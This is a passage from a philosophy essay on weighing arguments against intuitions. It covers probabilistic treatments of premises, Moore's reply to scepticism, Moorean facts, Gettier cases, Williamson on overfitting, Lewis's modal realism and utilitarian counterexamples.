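Every extra premise that an argument needs is another place where it can go wrong. With independent premises at 0.9 and the same intuition against the conclusion, the numbers fall quickly:

| Number of premises | Lowest consistent probability for C | All hold, before the intuition | All hold, ratio 3 | All hold, ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
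| 3 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Adams's rule no longer guarantees the conclusion any probability once an argument has ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each, or a hundred with a probability of 0.99 each. The lottery paradox, which Edgington retells, is an extreme case. For each of a million tickets, the claim that it will not win is almost certain. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, which is almost certainly false.

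However, an argument can have many premises without depending on all of them being true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, since a single wrong answer could make that false. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are, because that would still be true if any one of the answers were wrong.

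Backup premises help in the same way. Giving two separate reasons for a doubtful step makes an argument longer but also safer. Suppose a conclusion needs premise A, which has a probability of 0.9, and either B or C, which have probabilities of 0.8 each. Adding the three improbabilities gives an upper limit of 0.5 on the conclusion's improbability. But the argument fails only if A is false or B and C are both false, and the probability that B and C are both false is at most 0.2. The conclusion's improbability is therefore at most 0.3.

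An argument does not become weaker just because someone writes it out in more steps. If I am 90% sure of a premise and then split it into three parts, I should still be 90% sure that all three parts are true, unless I find a weakness while splitting it. The probability that they are all true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Because the parts may support one another, these later probabilities may be much higher than the ones we would give the same claims on their own.

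### Counting the same intuition twice

The calculation requires starting probabilities that leave out the intuition against the conclusion. Someone who already knows where an argument leads may give a premise 0.7 instead of 0.9 because they dislike the conclusion. If they then lower the premise again because the conclusion seems false, they count the same intuition twice. In the example with three premises at 0.9, an intuition with a likelihood ratio of 3 should lower the chance that all three hold to 0.49, but counting it twice lowers that chance to 0.25.

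People can make the same mistake when estimating how likely C is if a premise fails. If someone chose 0.1 because C sounds absurd, the model already includes the absurdity. One way to avoid this is to assess each premise before learning what it will be used to prove. That is often impossible with a famous argument, but we can still ask what we would have thought of the premise in an argument with a harmless conclusion.

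Yeo also warns against treating a belief as evidence for itself. If I believe that the surgeon must not operate, I shouldn't become more confident just because I notice that I believe it. Yeo therefore treats the intuition as the evidence and keeps it separate from the person's final confidence.

### Where the numbers come from

A doctor can measure how often a test gives false positives by using it on people known to be healthy. Nobody can check the judgement about the surgeon this way, as Cummins complained, but the arithmetic does show what each side has to believe. A critic of utilitarianism who relies heavily on the surgeon case has to think that few right acts would seem this wrong, while a utilitarian has to think that many would, or to have started out very sure of the principle.

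How much trust a premise should keep after it leads to a counterintuitive conclusion depends heavily on how probable it seemed beforehand. Once the consequences are stipulated, the transplant argument depends only on the utilitarian principle. Suppose two people agree that the intuition against the transplant is 30 times as likely if the principle is false as if it is true. If one started with a probability of 0.9 for the principle and the other with 0.99, they should end at about 0.23 and 0.77. Neither has made an error in reasoning, and the transplant case alone will not bring them to agreement.

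Edgington thinks exact degrees of belief are a useful idealisation, but that a result matters only if it still holds when the numbers change slightly. The difference between 0.03 and 0.3 in the first table is not small, but most people could not say which better describes their moral intuitions. The model is therefore more useful for showing which number a disagreement depends on than for settling the disagreement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, would limit the weight given to any single model in a decision.

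In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Mizrahi argues that a counterexample never refutes a philosophical theory by itself. It shows that either the theory is false or our judgements about such cases are not a good way to find the truth. Like Cummins, Mizrahi wants philosophers to show that their intuitions are reliable before using them against a theory.

Doubt about an intuition's reliability considerably weakens it as evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the intuition against C is worthless, so that C would seem false with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true, and an even chance that the intuition has a likelihood ratio of 30. If C is true, the chance that it seems false is the average of 0.9 and 0.03, which is 0.465. The overall ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.465, or about 2, which is far below the midpoint between 1 and 30. The chance that all three premises hold then falls from 0.73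 only to 0.59. But a ratio of 2 is still evidence, so Mizrahi's argument shows that a counterexample is inconclusive, not that we may ignore it.

### When the premises are intuitions too

If the premises also rest on intuition, doubts about intuition weaken them too. Suppose each of the three premises would have a probability of 0.5 without its intuitive appeal, and the intuitions for the premises and the intuition against C are equally reliable. If the intuitions are worthless, the probability that all three premises hold is 0.5³, or 0.125. It rises to 0.21 if every intuition has a likelihood ratio of 3, to 0.25 if the ratio is 9, and to 0.27 if it is 99.

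Trusting intuition more hardly helps the argument, because it strengthens the case against the conclusion as well as the case for the premises. Three intuitions support the premises and a fourth, equally good, opposes the conclusion. They conflict, so at least one of the four is wrong. To make the conclusion probable, a defender needs a kind of support for the premises that the intuition against the conclusion lacks.

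The transplant argument does better by this measure, since only one premise is in doubt. If the utilitarian principle and the judgement about the surgeon rest on equally reliable intuitions, the same calculation gives the principle a probability of about 0.52. We could then decide which one to give up with a little more evidence on either side.

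## When common sense outweighs an argument

Some valid arguments have conclusions that almost nobody can believe, even when they can't find a false premise. The best-known example is the sceptic's argument that nobody knows whether they have hands. G. E. Moore replied that he was surer that he had hands than he was of the premises. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is a good reason to reject the argument or only a refusal to think about it.

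### The sceptic's argument and Moore's reply

The sceptic asks us to imagine a brain in a vat, to which scientists feed exactly the experiences that a person with hands would have. The argument then runs:

1. My only evidence about my hands is how things appear to me.
2. Things would appear the same if I were a handless brain in a vat, so my evidence does not favour either possibility over the other.
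3. If my evidence does not favour a claim over an incompatible alternative, I do not know that the claim is true.
4. So I do not know that I have hands.

Anyone can repeat this argument themselves, about tables and other people as well as hands. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, finds the second premise extremely compelling. If both possibilities predict exactly the same appearance of a hand, it is hard to see how that appearance could favour one of them.

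In one of his two replies, a 1939 paper republished in Moore (1962), Moore pointed out one of his hands and then the other, and concluded that external things exist. He called this a perfectly rigorous proof because the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise to be true, and the conclusion followed from it. Wright (2002), in *Antisceptics Simple and Subtle*, grants that the argument is valid and that people must sometimes claim knowledge without proof, but thinks it fails to do what we expect of a proof. *Moore's Fourth Condition*, by Doulas, says that Moore had earlier set a further condition, that people must know the premises independently of the conclusion. A sceptic will say that Moore's proof fails this condition, since he can't know that he is looking at a hand unless he already has reason to believe in external things.

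Moore's other reply is defensive, and it has had more influence. The sceptic is trying to change our minds, so Moore only has to explain why we shouldn't change them. The three premises and the claim "I know that I have hands" form an inconsistent set. Moore is surest of the last claim, so he keeps it and concludes that one of the premises is false. This original Moorean response doesn't have to rely on premises the sceptic would accept, and Wright thinks Moore can plausibly claim that his own premise is more certain than the sceptic's weakest one.

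The sceptic concludes that Moore doesn't know he has hands, not that he has none. Moore must therefore compare his confidence in the sceptic's premises with his confidence that he *knows* he has hands. Someone who was almost certain of having hands, but much less certain that this counts as knowledge, would have a weaker reply.

William Lycan, who defends Moore, considers the objection that treating common sense as innocent until proven guilty rules the sceptic out by fiat, since the sceptic's hypothesis could be presumed innocent too. One answer is that nobody has the impression of being a brain in a vat, whereas nearly everybody has the impression of having hands. But the sceptic's premises also seem true to many people, so Moore still has to explain why common sense should outweigh them.

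### Moorean facts

David Lewis called something a Moorean fact if we know it "better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument to the contrary". His example was that we know a lot. Lewis was also drawn to the idea that knowledge requires ruling out every possibility of error, but he would have given up that idea rather than deny that we know a lot. David Armstrong gave another example, that things move. He allowed that philosophers may not have fully understood Zeno's arguments against motion after 2,500 years, but he didn't think those arguments should persuade anyone.

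Kelly, in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of a 2005 paper, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of Lewis's definition of a Moorean fact. On the weak reading, we know a Moorean fact better than the premises of any argument philosophers have proposed against it so far, but we would still have to examine a better argument if one appeared. The strong reading covers future arguments as well. Kelly suspects that the sceptic cannot win on the strong reading, and that we can know this before hearing the details of the argument. He means that it would never be reasonable to be persuaded, not that people are too stubborn to be. He also leaves open the possibility that an unusual experience or a scientific discovery could undermine a Moorean fact.

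According to *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* (Pickavance 2011), a person who calls a belief a Moorean fact adopts a policy of judging any argument against it to be bad, and predicts that they will never meet an argument that makes it rational to give the belief up. But the policy makes the prediction look better supported than it is, because someone who judges every argument against a belief to be bad will never think they have found a good one, whatever the belief. We therefore need a reason to think that a particular belief deserves this treatment.

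### Refusing an argument without finding the flaw

Suppose a student reads this proof. Let a = b. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², so (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b gives a + b = b, and since a = b, this means that 2 = 1. Even if the student doesn't notice that cancelling a − b means dividing by zero, they should still conclude that there is a mistake somewhere.

Kelly treats such cases as a choice between two explanations. When we look carefully for a flaw in an argument and find none, either the argument has no flaw or it has one that we missed. We should accept the conclusion if the first explanation is better and reject it if the second is. A Moorean thinks a hidden flaw is always the better explanation when an argument goes against a Moorean fact.

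Kelly admits that the Moorean's refusal to give up common sense is hard to distinguish from dogmatism, but he adds that it would be an unusually modest kind, because it comes from the Moorean's doubts about their own abilities. The sceptic doubts whether appearances are a guide to reality, yet wants us to trust the argument because it appears flawless.

How reasonable it is to blame a hidden flaw depends on our skill and on the argument. An expert who has spent years on a three-line argument has less reason to do so than a beginner facing forty pages of algebra. The sceptic's argument is short, and philosophers have studied arguments like it for centuries, so any hidden flaw is probably a false premise that seems true rather than a slip in the logic. This is quite possible, but a Moorean still has to count the long search as some evidence that there is no flaw.

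### Which claim is more plausible

Rinard first objects to the rule that we should keep a common-sense claim because it is more plausible than the philosophical premises against it. She asks what "more plausible" means and finds a problem with each answer.

Calling a common-sense claim more plausible than an argument's premise could mean that the claim seems more worthy of belief before we have thought about it. But first impressions sometimes rank the two wrongly. There seem, obviously, to be more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers. The principle that two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members one to one takes some thought to accept. But we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without leaving out any number from either set, so mathematicians keep the principle and give up the obvious claim. A critic might say that they just chose a definition of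 size for infinite sets. That objection doesn't apply to the Monty Hall problem, where anyone who stays with their first door because switching seems pointless will win fewer prizes on average.

Perhaps the more plausible claim is the one that seems more worthy of belief after careful reflection. If so, a sceptic who still finds her premises more compelling after such reflection ought to give up the common-sense belief, and philosophy will have overturned common sense for her.

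Finally, the more plausible claim could be the one that is more worthy of belief, whatever anyone thinks. But the sceptic believes that her premises are more worthy of belief than the claim that Moore has hands. If Moore insists on the opposite, he has restated his view without giving a reason for it.

Rinard is right that none of these readings guarantees that common sense will outweigh the sceptic's argument. The second reading is still reasonable advice for someone deciding what to believe. It allows them to reject the argument only after thinking about it.

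### Particular cases and general principles

Kelly agrees that the comparison of plausibility does not protect common sense, so he defends Moore in another way. He distinguishes between particularists, who give more weight to judgements about particular cases, and methodists, who give more weight to general principles. Most philosophers are somewhere in between. His argument, as Rinard and Pickavance report it, goes as follows:

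1. We sometimes rightly give up a general principle because of one counterexample.
2. So a method that gives principles far more weight than cases is mistaken.
3. The sceptic's argument needs a general principle about knowledge or evidence.
4. To keep that principle, we would have to give up a huge number of judgements about cases, such as that I know I have hands and that I know there is a table here.
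5. So on any acceptable method, we should give up the principle.

Kelly's main example for the first step is Edmund Gettier's attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Their belief is true and justified, but most philosophers judge that they don't know the time. Cases like this persuaded most of them to abandon the theory. Kelly thinks that if one case can defeat a principle, thousands should certainly defeat the sceptic's.

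Rinard replies that a single principle can justify rejecting many judgements about cases. Suppose a gambler has judged hundreds of times that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads. In a class on probability he learns that independent tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to land either way. If he understands why, he should keep the principle and give up all the judgements. Their number gave them no extra support, because they all came from the same confusion.

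Her other example is closer to scepticism. A man she calls Ordinary, who has never studied philosophy, thinks he is justified in being *certain* that there is a book on the table and that the sun will rise tomorrow. A philosopher tells him about deceiving demons and points out that nobody is justified in being certain of something if they can't rule out a possibility in which it is false. Most philosophers who study knowledge and justification would tell Ordinary to accept this and give up his claims to justified certainty. The sceptic asks us to give up our claims to know much the same things. If a rule protects our claims to knowledge because there are so many of them, it would also protect Ordinary's claims to justified certainty.

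A Moorean can answer that the principle about certainty is more believable than the sceptic's principle about knowledge, and I think most people who compare the two would agree. But the Moorean is then comparing plausibility again, and no longer relying on the number of cases.

Pickavance doubts that there is a real distinction between particularists and methodists. "I know that I have hands" can be restated as a method of rejecting any argument that I don't, and a method such as "count only what comes from the senses as knowledge" can be restated as a claim about knowledge. He also can't find a satisfactory way to separate particular claims from general ones. "Introspection is a source of knowledge" sounds general, but "I know that introspection is a source of knowledge" attributes a single piece of knowledge to a single person, just as "I know my son's name" does.

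Pickavance argues that even if the line exists, Kelly's notion of a Moorean fact doesn't favour judgements about cases over general principles. Mooreans already include general claims among their fixed points, such as that induction is rational or that no claim is both true and false. A sceptic can therefore use Moore's method too, by declaring her own principle about knowledge a Moorean fact and rejecting any argument against it.

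He also points out that philosophers often keep a principle and reject a judgement that conflicts with it. "This sentence is false" seems to be both true and false, yet very few of them give up the principle that nothing can be both. Keeping a judgement about a case can also require drastic changes to our other beliefs. Suppose I know that I won't be able to afford a trip to France next summer, and that I could afford it if I won the lottery. I can then deduce that my ticket will lose, but it seems that I don't know that. If I keep this judgement and the principle that deduction extends knowledge, I have to give up my claim to know that I won't be able to afford the trip, and then countless similar claims about what I won't be able to buy.

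Pickavance still thinks that sceptics will almost always lose, because their principles are much less plausible than the claim that we know we have hands. A sceptic can dispute this judgement about the premises, and it doesn't show that she has broken a rule of method.

### How much we would have to change

Another defence of common sense draws on reflective equilibrium. In Gilbert Harman's version, we should resolve a conflict among our beliefs by making the smallest change that leaves them simple and coherent. Giving up one premise about evidence is a much smaller change than giving up every claim to know about the outside world, so Harman concludes that we should reject the premise.

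Rinard objects with a story. You have always lived in a remote village, and a traveller called Alice has spent many evenings telling you about the rest of the world. You have believed everything she says. Then your friend Bert, who has an excellent record of spotting liars, tells you that Alice made it all up. If Alice had told you only one thing, you should obviously believe Bert. Rinard thinks you should also believe him when she has told you a thousand things, although you will have to give up a thousand beliefs.

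Harman could reply that trusting Bert in general but not here is incoherent unless you have an explanation for his mistake. Rinard therefore imagines that you decide Bert is jealous of the time you spend with Alice. You have no good evidence for this, but believing it makes your beliefs coherent again and lets you keep nearly all of them. This is wishful thinking, but under Harman's rule it seems to be what you should do.

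But your beliefs about distant countries get their support from your belief that Alice is honest, so they can't support it in return. Similarly, if my beliefs about tables, trains and other people all depend on trusting my senses, I can't defend my senses by counting how many beliefs I would lose without them. Rinard's story shows only that the number of these beliefs doesn't strengthen the Moorean's case, so a Moorean may still say that some of them are individually hard to doubt.

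### Physics against common sense

Rinard also gives a positive argument that philosophy can overturn common sense. Most of her opponents accept that science can. Before Einstein, people assumed that two events either happen at the same time or don't. According to special relativity, whether they do depends on the reference frame, roughly the state of motion from which someone measures them, and no frame is more correct than the others.

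The rival neo-Lorentzian theory makes the same predictions but adds that one frame is correct, although no experiment could reveal which. It keeps the common-sense view of time, but physicists reject it as needlessly complicated. So anyone who gives up the common-sense view here relies on the assumption that we should prefer simpler theories, which Rinard counts as philosophical. She argues that if one philosophical assumption can outweigh a common-sense belief, an argument made up entirely of such assumptions could overturn another common-sense belief. She finds the sceptic's premise that appearances are neutral between having hands and being a brain in a vat at least as obvious as the preference for simplicity.

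One objection is that we trust scientists' assumptions because science has been so successful. Rinard answers that the first scientist, without that record of success, could have reasonably accepted relativity on the same evidence.

Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, gives a deeper reason for treating science differently. A scientific theory can make a surprising prediction that comes true. Suppose we give a theory 1 chance in 10,000, and it predicts something that we would otherwise consider a one-in-a-million event. If the event happens, the theory's probability rises to about 0.99. Even people who doubt the theory can check the prediction. But a philosopher's claim that chairs do not exist doesn't predict any surprising observation, so it can't gain support this way.

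We can't answer Rinard by appealing to predictions alone, because the neo-Lorentzian theory makes the same predictions as special relativity. But the predictions do show why her example may not help the sceptic. Experiments had already ruled out the older physics that included absolute time, and anyone who wanted to keep absolute time had to add a correct frame of reference that nobody could detect. Observation had therefore already weakened the belief in absolute time when people rejected it for the sake of simplicity.

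The same is true of Rinard's examples of evidence against having hands. In one, you agree to donate your hands for a cancer drug, and surgeons say that they have replaced them with perfect copies. In another, you wake up to see a line of text across the bottom of your vision, saying that you are a brain in a vat and correctly predicting your next experiences. In both cases you should probably stop believing that you have real hands, and you need assumptions about evidence to reach that conclusion. But something has also happened to you that would be very surprising if your old belief were true, and the sceptic can't point to any such event.

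### Common-sense beliefs that turned out false

People once took it for granted that the Earth was flat, that the Sun went round it, and that some races were naturally more intelligent than others. Someone following Moore's rule in 1600 could have wrongly rejected the claim that the Earth moves through space, because he was more certain that the ground was still than he was of any astronomer's premise.

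Kelly accepts that much of common sense changes but thinks it has a "Hard Core" that does not, such as the belief that many people have lived on the Earth. Rinard replies that ordinary claims can turn out false too. I would have been as sure that my bed was where it was yesterday as that I have hands, but if the Earth moves, the bed is somewhere else. A Moorean can say that the bed is still in the same place in the room, which is all that most people meant. Tables are mostly empty space, but they still hold up cups. In both examples, the everyday claim is true but a theory about what makes it true is false. The beliefs about race can't be defended this way, because people applied them to particular men and women and were wrong about those individuals.

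Kelly thinks it is too much to ask that a method lead us to the truth even if common sense were completely wrong. If a demon faked all our experimental results, good scientific methods would lead us further astray, and we don't count that against the methods. Kelly's point is fair, but it concerns people whose starting beliefs are nearly all false. The gambler is wrong about one subject and has enough true beliefs to find his mistake, unless he adopts a policy of not listening to objections.

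### Moorean replies in ethics

Some philosophers argue that there are no moral facts, so nothing is wrong. A Moorean can answer that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and that we are surer of this than of any premise about what sorts of facts exist. This reply has the same form as Moore's, but it is less clear why confidence in a moral claim should be evidence for it. Common sense includes a rough account of how we know about hands, which reflect light into our eyes and which we can touch, but philosophers have no equally accepted account of how we detect wrongness.

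Moral common sense also has a worse record. A slave owner in the eighteenth century might have been surer that slavery was permissible than of any premise in an abolitionist's argument, and no experiment would have shown him that he was wrong. When experience can't easily expose a mistake, we have to rely more on argument to correct it. Always siding with common sense would leave such mistakes in place.

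But an abolitionist could also appeal to common sense by asking whether it would be permissible to enslave the owner's own children. The owner also benefited from judging slavery permissible, and the people he enslaved had every reason to reject that judgement. People who have nothing to gain from the answer agree that torturing a child for fun is wrong, which makes that judgement much safer to rely on when an argument contradicts it.

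### When the Moorean response is reasonable

A person should think carefully about the premises before comparing them with the conclusion. Otherwise they will side with claims that only seem obvious, such as that there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers. They should also ask whether the argument brings new evidence. If it does, confidence they formed without that evidence is a poor guide, as it was for a man in 1600 who was sure the Earth stood still, once astronomers had telescopes. If the argument only rearranges what everyone already believed, they have more reason to suspect a false premise.

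Common sense also deserves more weight when mistakes of the relevant kind usually come to light. For example, people who are wrong about where their hands are soon knock something over. This evidence takes the senses for granted, as a sceptic will object, but someone who is only defending a belief may use what they already accept. Finally, many confident judgements count for little if one confusion could have produced them all, as it did for the gambler.

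By these standards we have a very strong case for continuing to believe that we have hands. We have a weaker case for continuing to say that we *know* it, because the sceptic charges that we misapply the concept of knowledge, as Ordinary misapplied the concept of justified certainty. The utilitarian offers no new observation against the judgement that the surgeon may not operate, but no result would expose that judgement if it were mistaken. A critic of utilitarianism can therefore give a Moorean response, but with less confidence than Moore had about his hands.

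## When a simple theory outweighs a counterexample

Many philosophers will abandon a theory because of a single invented case, though few are as sure of their judgements about such cases as Moore was that he had hands. In a three-page paper, Gettier (1963) used two short stories to attack the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, asks whether philosophers should have kept the theory and given up their judgement that the people in the stories lack knowledge.

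### Knowledge and the man in Barcelona

In one of Gettier's stories, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has always owned one in the past, and he has just offered Smith a lift in a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact the Ford is rented and Jones doesn't own one, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true, and he is justified in holding it because it follows from something he has good reason to believe. Most philosophers judge that he still doesn't *know* it, since he is right only by luck.

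Weatherson notices that moral philosophers count the transplant case against utilitarianism but rarely treat it as immediately fatal, whereas philosophers of knowledge do treat Gettier's stories that way. He suspects that the philosophers of knowledge are wrong to do so. Although some early surveys suggested that people in different cultures disagree about Gettier cases, he assumes for the sake of argument that everyone shares the intuition.

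Intuitions about how to classify things have often been wrong. People once thought that whales were fish and that the sun was not a star. They thought the most important thing fish had in common was living in water, and the most important thing about stars was shining in the night sky. We now say that they were wrong, not that they used "fish" and "star" with different meanings and were right in their own language. To keep their judgement about whales, a biologist would need a category like "fish or whale", which would be much less useful than either category alone.

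According to Weatherson, respecting a faulty intuition would typically mean replacing a simple, systematic and largely successful theory with a complicated one full of exceptions and "or"s. He thinks the Gettier intuition may be another example. After 1963 some philosophers excluded cases like Smith's by adding the condition that a person's reasoning must not contain a false step. Others then imagined a driver in an area full of fake barns who happens to look at the only real one. His reasoning has no false step, but many people judge that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Philosophers went on to propose more conditions, and others responded with more counterexamples.

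Weatherson would judge a theory of knowledge by four tests:

1. It should conflict with few intuitions, and strong intuitions count for more than weak ones.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences. For example, a rule for good decisions should not give different answers when someone merely redescribes the options.
3. It should pick out something theoretically important and explain it in terms that are also important.
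4. It should be simple.

The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on the first test, but Weatherson thinks it may do well enough on the others to be correct. He rejects the even simpler theory that a person knows every truth as long as they exist, because it conflicts with almost every judgement anyone makes about knowledge. A counterexample counts less against a theory if the case is obscure or fantastic, or if we can explain why the mistaken intuition arises. Even so, Weatherson calls his conclusion about knowledge possible but perhaps not likely.

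One might object that he is only proposing a new meaning for "know". He answers, following David Lewis, that a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with agreement with how people use the word. Naturalness is roughly how much the things a word applies to really have in common. So everyone can misapply a word, as people once misapplied "fish".

Weatherson credits Peter Klein with a better objection. Gettier's stories may show that justified true belief mixes two unrelated things: beliefs that are justified, in some sense, because they are true, and beliefs that are justified and true only by coincidence. If so, the theory wasn't simple to begin with, and we lose little by rejecting it. Weatherson finds this argument at least initially compelling, and thinks philosophers should use counterexamples this way, to test whether a theory groups things that belong together.

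### What a counterexample refutes

Mizrahi compares Gettier's argument to an old argument against Copernicus. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year, and nobody could see this shift. Copernicus was right about the Earth. The argument failed because it relied on the false assumption that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. Mizrahi argues that Gettier's stories likewise show only that either the theory is false or we don't judge such cases reliably.

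The two arguments are not quite parallel. Copernicus's theory implies a visible shift only if we add an assumption about distances, whereas the theory that knowledge is justified true belief implies on its own that Smith knows. If he doesn't know, the theory is false, however we found that out. Mizrahi's assumption bears on why we should believe that Smith doesn't know.

Someone who distrusts all judgements about imagined cases also loses the best reason to reject the theory that people know every truth. A defender of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief therefore needs a reason to distrust the judgement about Smith in particular.

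### Williamson on heuristics and overfitting

Timothy Williamson's book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) describes where such reasons might come from. A heuristic is a quick rule of thumb that is reliable enough to be useful, such as sniffing food to check whether it is safe. In *Heuristics* (2023), a draft of the book's first chapter, Williamson argues that people use many heuristics without knowing it and that some apparent counterexamples are by-products of these heuristics. He calls them "fool's counterexamples", by analogy with fool's gold.

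One heuristic is that small changes don't matter. If you learned yesterday who a country's president was, you assume today that the same person is in office. The heuristic nearly always works, but it also makes it seem that losing one hair can never make a man bald. If that were true, a man could lose every hair without becoming bald. Greco explains in *Biting Bullets* that Williamson thinks there is an exact number of hairs at which baldness ends, although nobody can know what it is. Most people find this incredible, but Williamson accepts it because it lets him keep classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, and because he can explain why an exact number seems absurd.

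Even when each judgement is reliable, a large collection of them probably contains a mistake. Suppose philosophers have fifty standard cases about knowledge, and each accepted judgement has a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is about 22%. A correct theory would then probably conflict with at least one accepted judgement, so philosophers who rejected every theory with a counterexample would probably reject the correct one.

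In the draft chapter *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Williamson (2023) compares this to a problem in statistics. Scientists overfit when they make a theory so flexible that it fits the errors in their data along with the pattern. Suppose a spring stretches 1 cm for every kilogram we hang on it. We measure the stretch at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg, but at 2 kg we write down 3 cm instead of 2. Let x be the weight in kilograms and y the stretch in centimetres. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, and the best-fitting one here is y = x + 0.2. With five, we can fit every reading exactly, including the wrong one, using the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4.

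| Weight (kg) | True stretch (cm) | Our reading | Straight line | Exact-fit curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | none yet | 5.2 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | none yet | 6.2 | 51 |

The line misses every reading, but it predicts the next two well, and we can use it to find which reading to check. The curve predicts them badly and doesn't help us notice that anything went wrong. If we then measure 5 cm at 5 kg and fit a new curve exactly to all six readings, the prediction for 6 kg changes from 51 cm to −9 cm.

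Williamson thinks philosophers did something similar when they added a new condition to their theory of knowledge after each counterexample. The theories grew more complicated but kept failing on new cases. He compares the extra conditions to the epicycles, or circles upon circles, that ancient astronomers added to make their model fit the planets' movements.

Some modern AI systems predict well despite having enormous numbers of adjustable parameters, which seems to contradict the advice to keep models simple. Williamson replies that philosophers want to understand their subject, not only to predict verdicts. A system trained on human judgements about cases might imitate them very accurately, but it would not show which judgements were mistaken.

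Williamson favours simple theories, but he doesn't defend the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. He says a defender would have to identify the heuristic that misleads us about Smith, give independent evidence that we use it, and show that it produces our judgement about him. The defender would also have to explain why "know" refers to justified true belief despite that judgement, rather than to something Smith lacks. Williamson knows of no promising attempt. He adds that we readily say a cat knows where the mouse went, but it would be odd to ask whether the cat's belief is justified.

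Williamson also finds a hidden "or" in the theory. In simple formal models, a person has a justified true belief in a claim exactly when the claim is equivalent to "A or B", where A is true and the person is justified in believing B. Smith's belief has this form, where A is "Brown is in Barcelona" and B is "Jones owns a Ford". Williamson therefore concludes, much as Klein does, that justified true belief is an artificial category with a short description.

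A short description is thus poor evidence of simplicity. Counting a theory's adjustable numbers can also mislead. A wave with only three adjustable numbers can match almost any set of readings if it oscillates fast enough, but scientists would prefer a smooth curve with four unless they had a reason to expect waves.

### Lewis and the incredulous stare

Lewis accepted an even stranger conclusion for the sake of a powerful theory. According to his modal realism, other possible worlds are as real as ours but have no connection to it in space or time. On this view, there could have been talking donkeys because some other world contains them. Lewis complained that people often responded with an "incredulous stare" and no argument.

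In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), David Lewis compared possible worlds to sets. Mathematicians accept a vast number of sets because this lets them build nearly all of mathematics from very few basic ideas. Possible worlds similarly let philosophers explain what is possible, what would have happened if things had gone differently, and what people believe. Lewis took this usefulness as a reason to think the worlds exist, though not a conclusive one. He admitted that disagreeing so sharply with common sense counted seriously against his theory, but argued that the theory's usefulness outweighed this. Much of the book argues against alternatives meant to provide the same benefits with less conflict with common sense, such as treating a possible world as a set of sentences.

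The incredulous stare seems to be weak evidence against Lewis. Nobody could observe these worlds even if they existed, so they would probably seem incredible to us either way, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But a critic can reply that the theory's usefulness is also weak evidence for it, because talking about possible worlds would probably help philosophers just as much if the worlds were fictional. Lewis therefore needs his arguments against the substitutes, and most philosophers who use possible worlds think some substitute is good enough.

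### Smart and the innocent man

H. J. McCloskey put to utilitarians the case of a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. J. J. C. Smart, after whom "outsmart" is named, thought that a real sheriff would hardly ever be in this position, but he admitted that it was possible and that utilitarianism would then require the sheriff to frame the man. He wrote in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) that he was unhappy about this consequence even in his most utilitarian moods.

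Smart kept the theory anyway. He suspected that our feelings about such cases come from moral training in childhood, and the general principle sometimes appealed to him more than any particular rule because of its generality. But he saw that training might equally explain the principle's appeal. He didn't believe anyone could prove an ethical principle, and he addressed readers who shared his benevolent attitude towards everyone. His acceptance of the sheriff's act was therefore a commitment more than a claim to have found an error in McCloskey's judgement.

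### Fitting principles to moral intuitions

Beckstead (2013), in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, gives a more general reason for resisting counterexamples. He compares moral principles to curves fitted to data, and intuitions about cases to data points that may contain errors. Because he thinks moral intuitions are often biased, he recommends judging a moral view by how well it handles whole classes of cases, instead of dismissing it over a few. The economist Robin Hanson had argued similarly in *Why health is not special* that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer. He thinks this might lead us to something as simple as utilitarianism, but doesn't have to.

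How strongly counterexamples count against a simple theory depends on how often our judgements about cases are wrong. Suppose a complex moral theory agrees with all ten of our judgements and a simple one agrees with only seven, but we thought the simple theory ten times as probable before looking at the cases. The seven shared judgements don't favour either theory. If each judgement has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, each of the three that only the complex theory agrees with multiplies the odds against the simple theory by (1 − e)/e.

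| Chance that a judgement is wrong | Odds of simple theory to complex theory |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 686 |
| 0.30 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 0.40 | 3 to 1 |

If one bias would make all three judgements wrong, they count as roughly one judgement. Even with an error rate of 0.05, the odds against the simple theory are then only about 2 to 1. A defender of the simple theory should therefore look for a common source of error in the judgements that conflict with it. They also need to justify the starting odds of 10 to 1.

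### Is morality simple?

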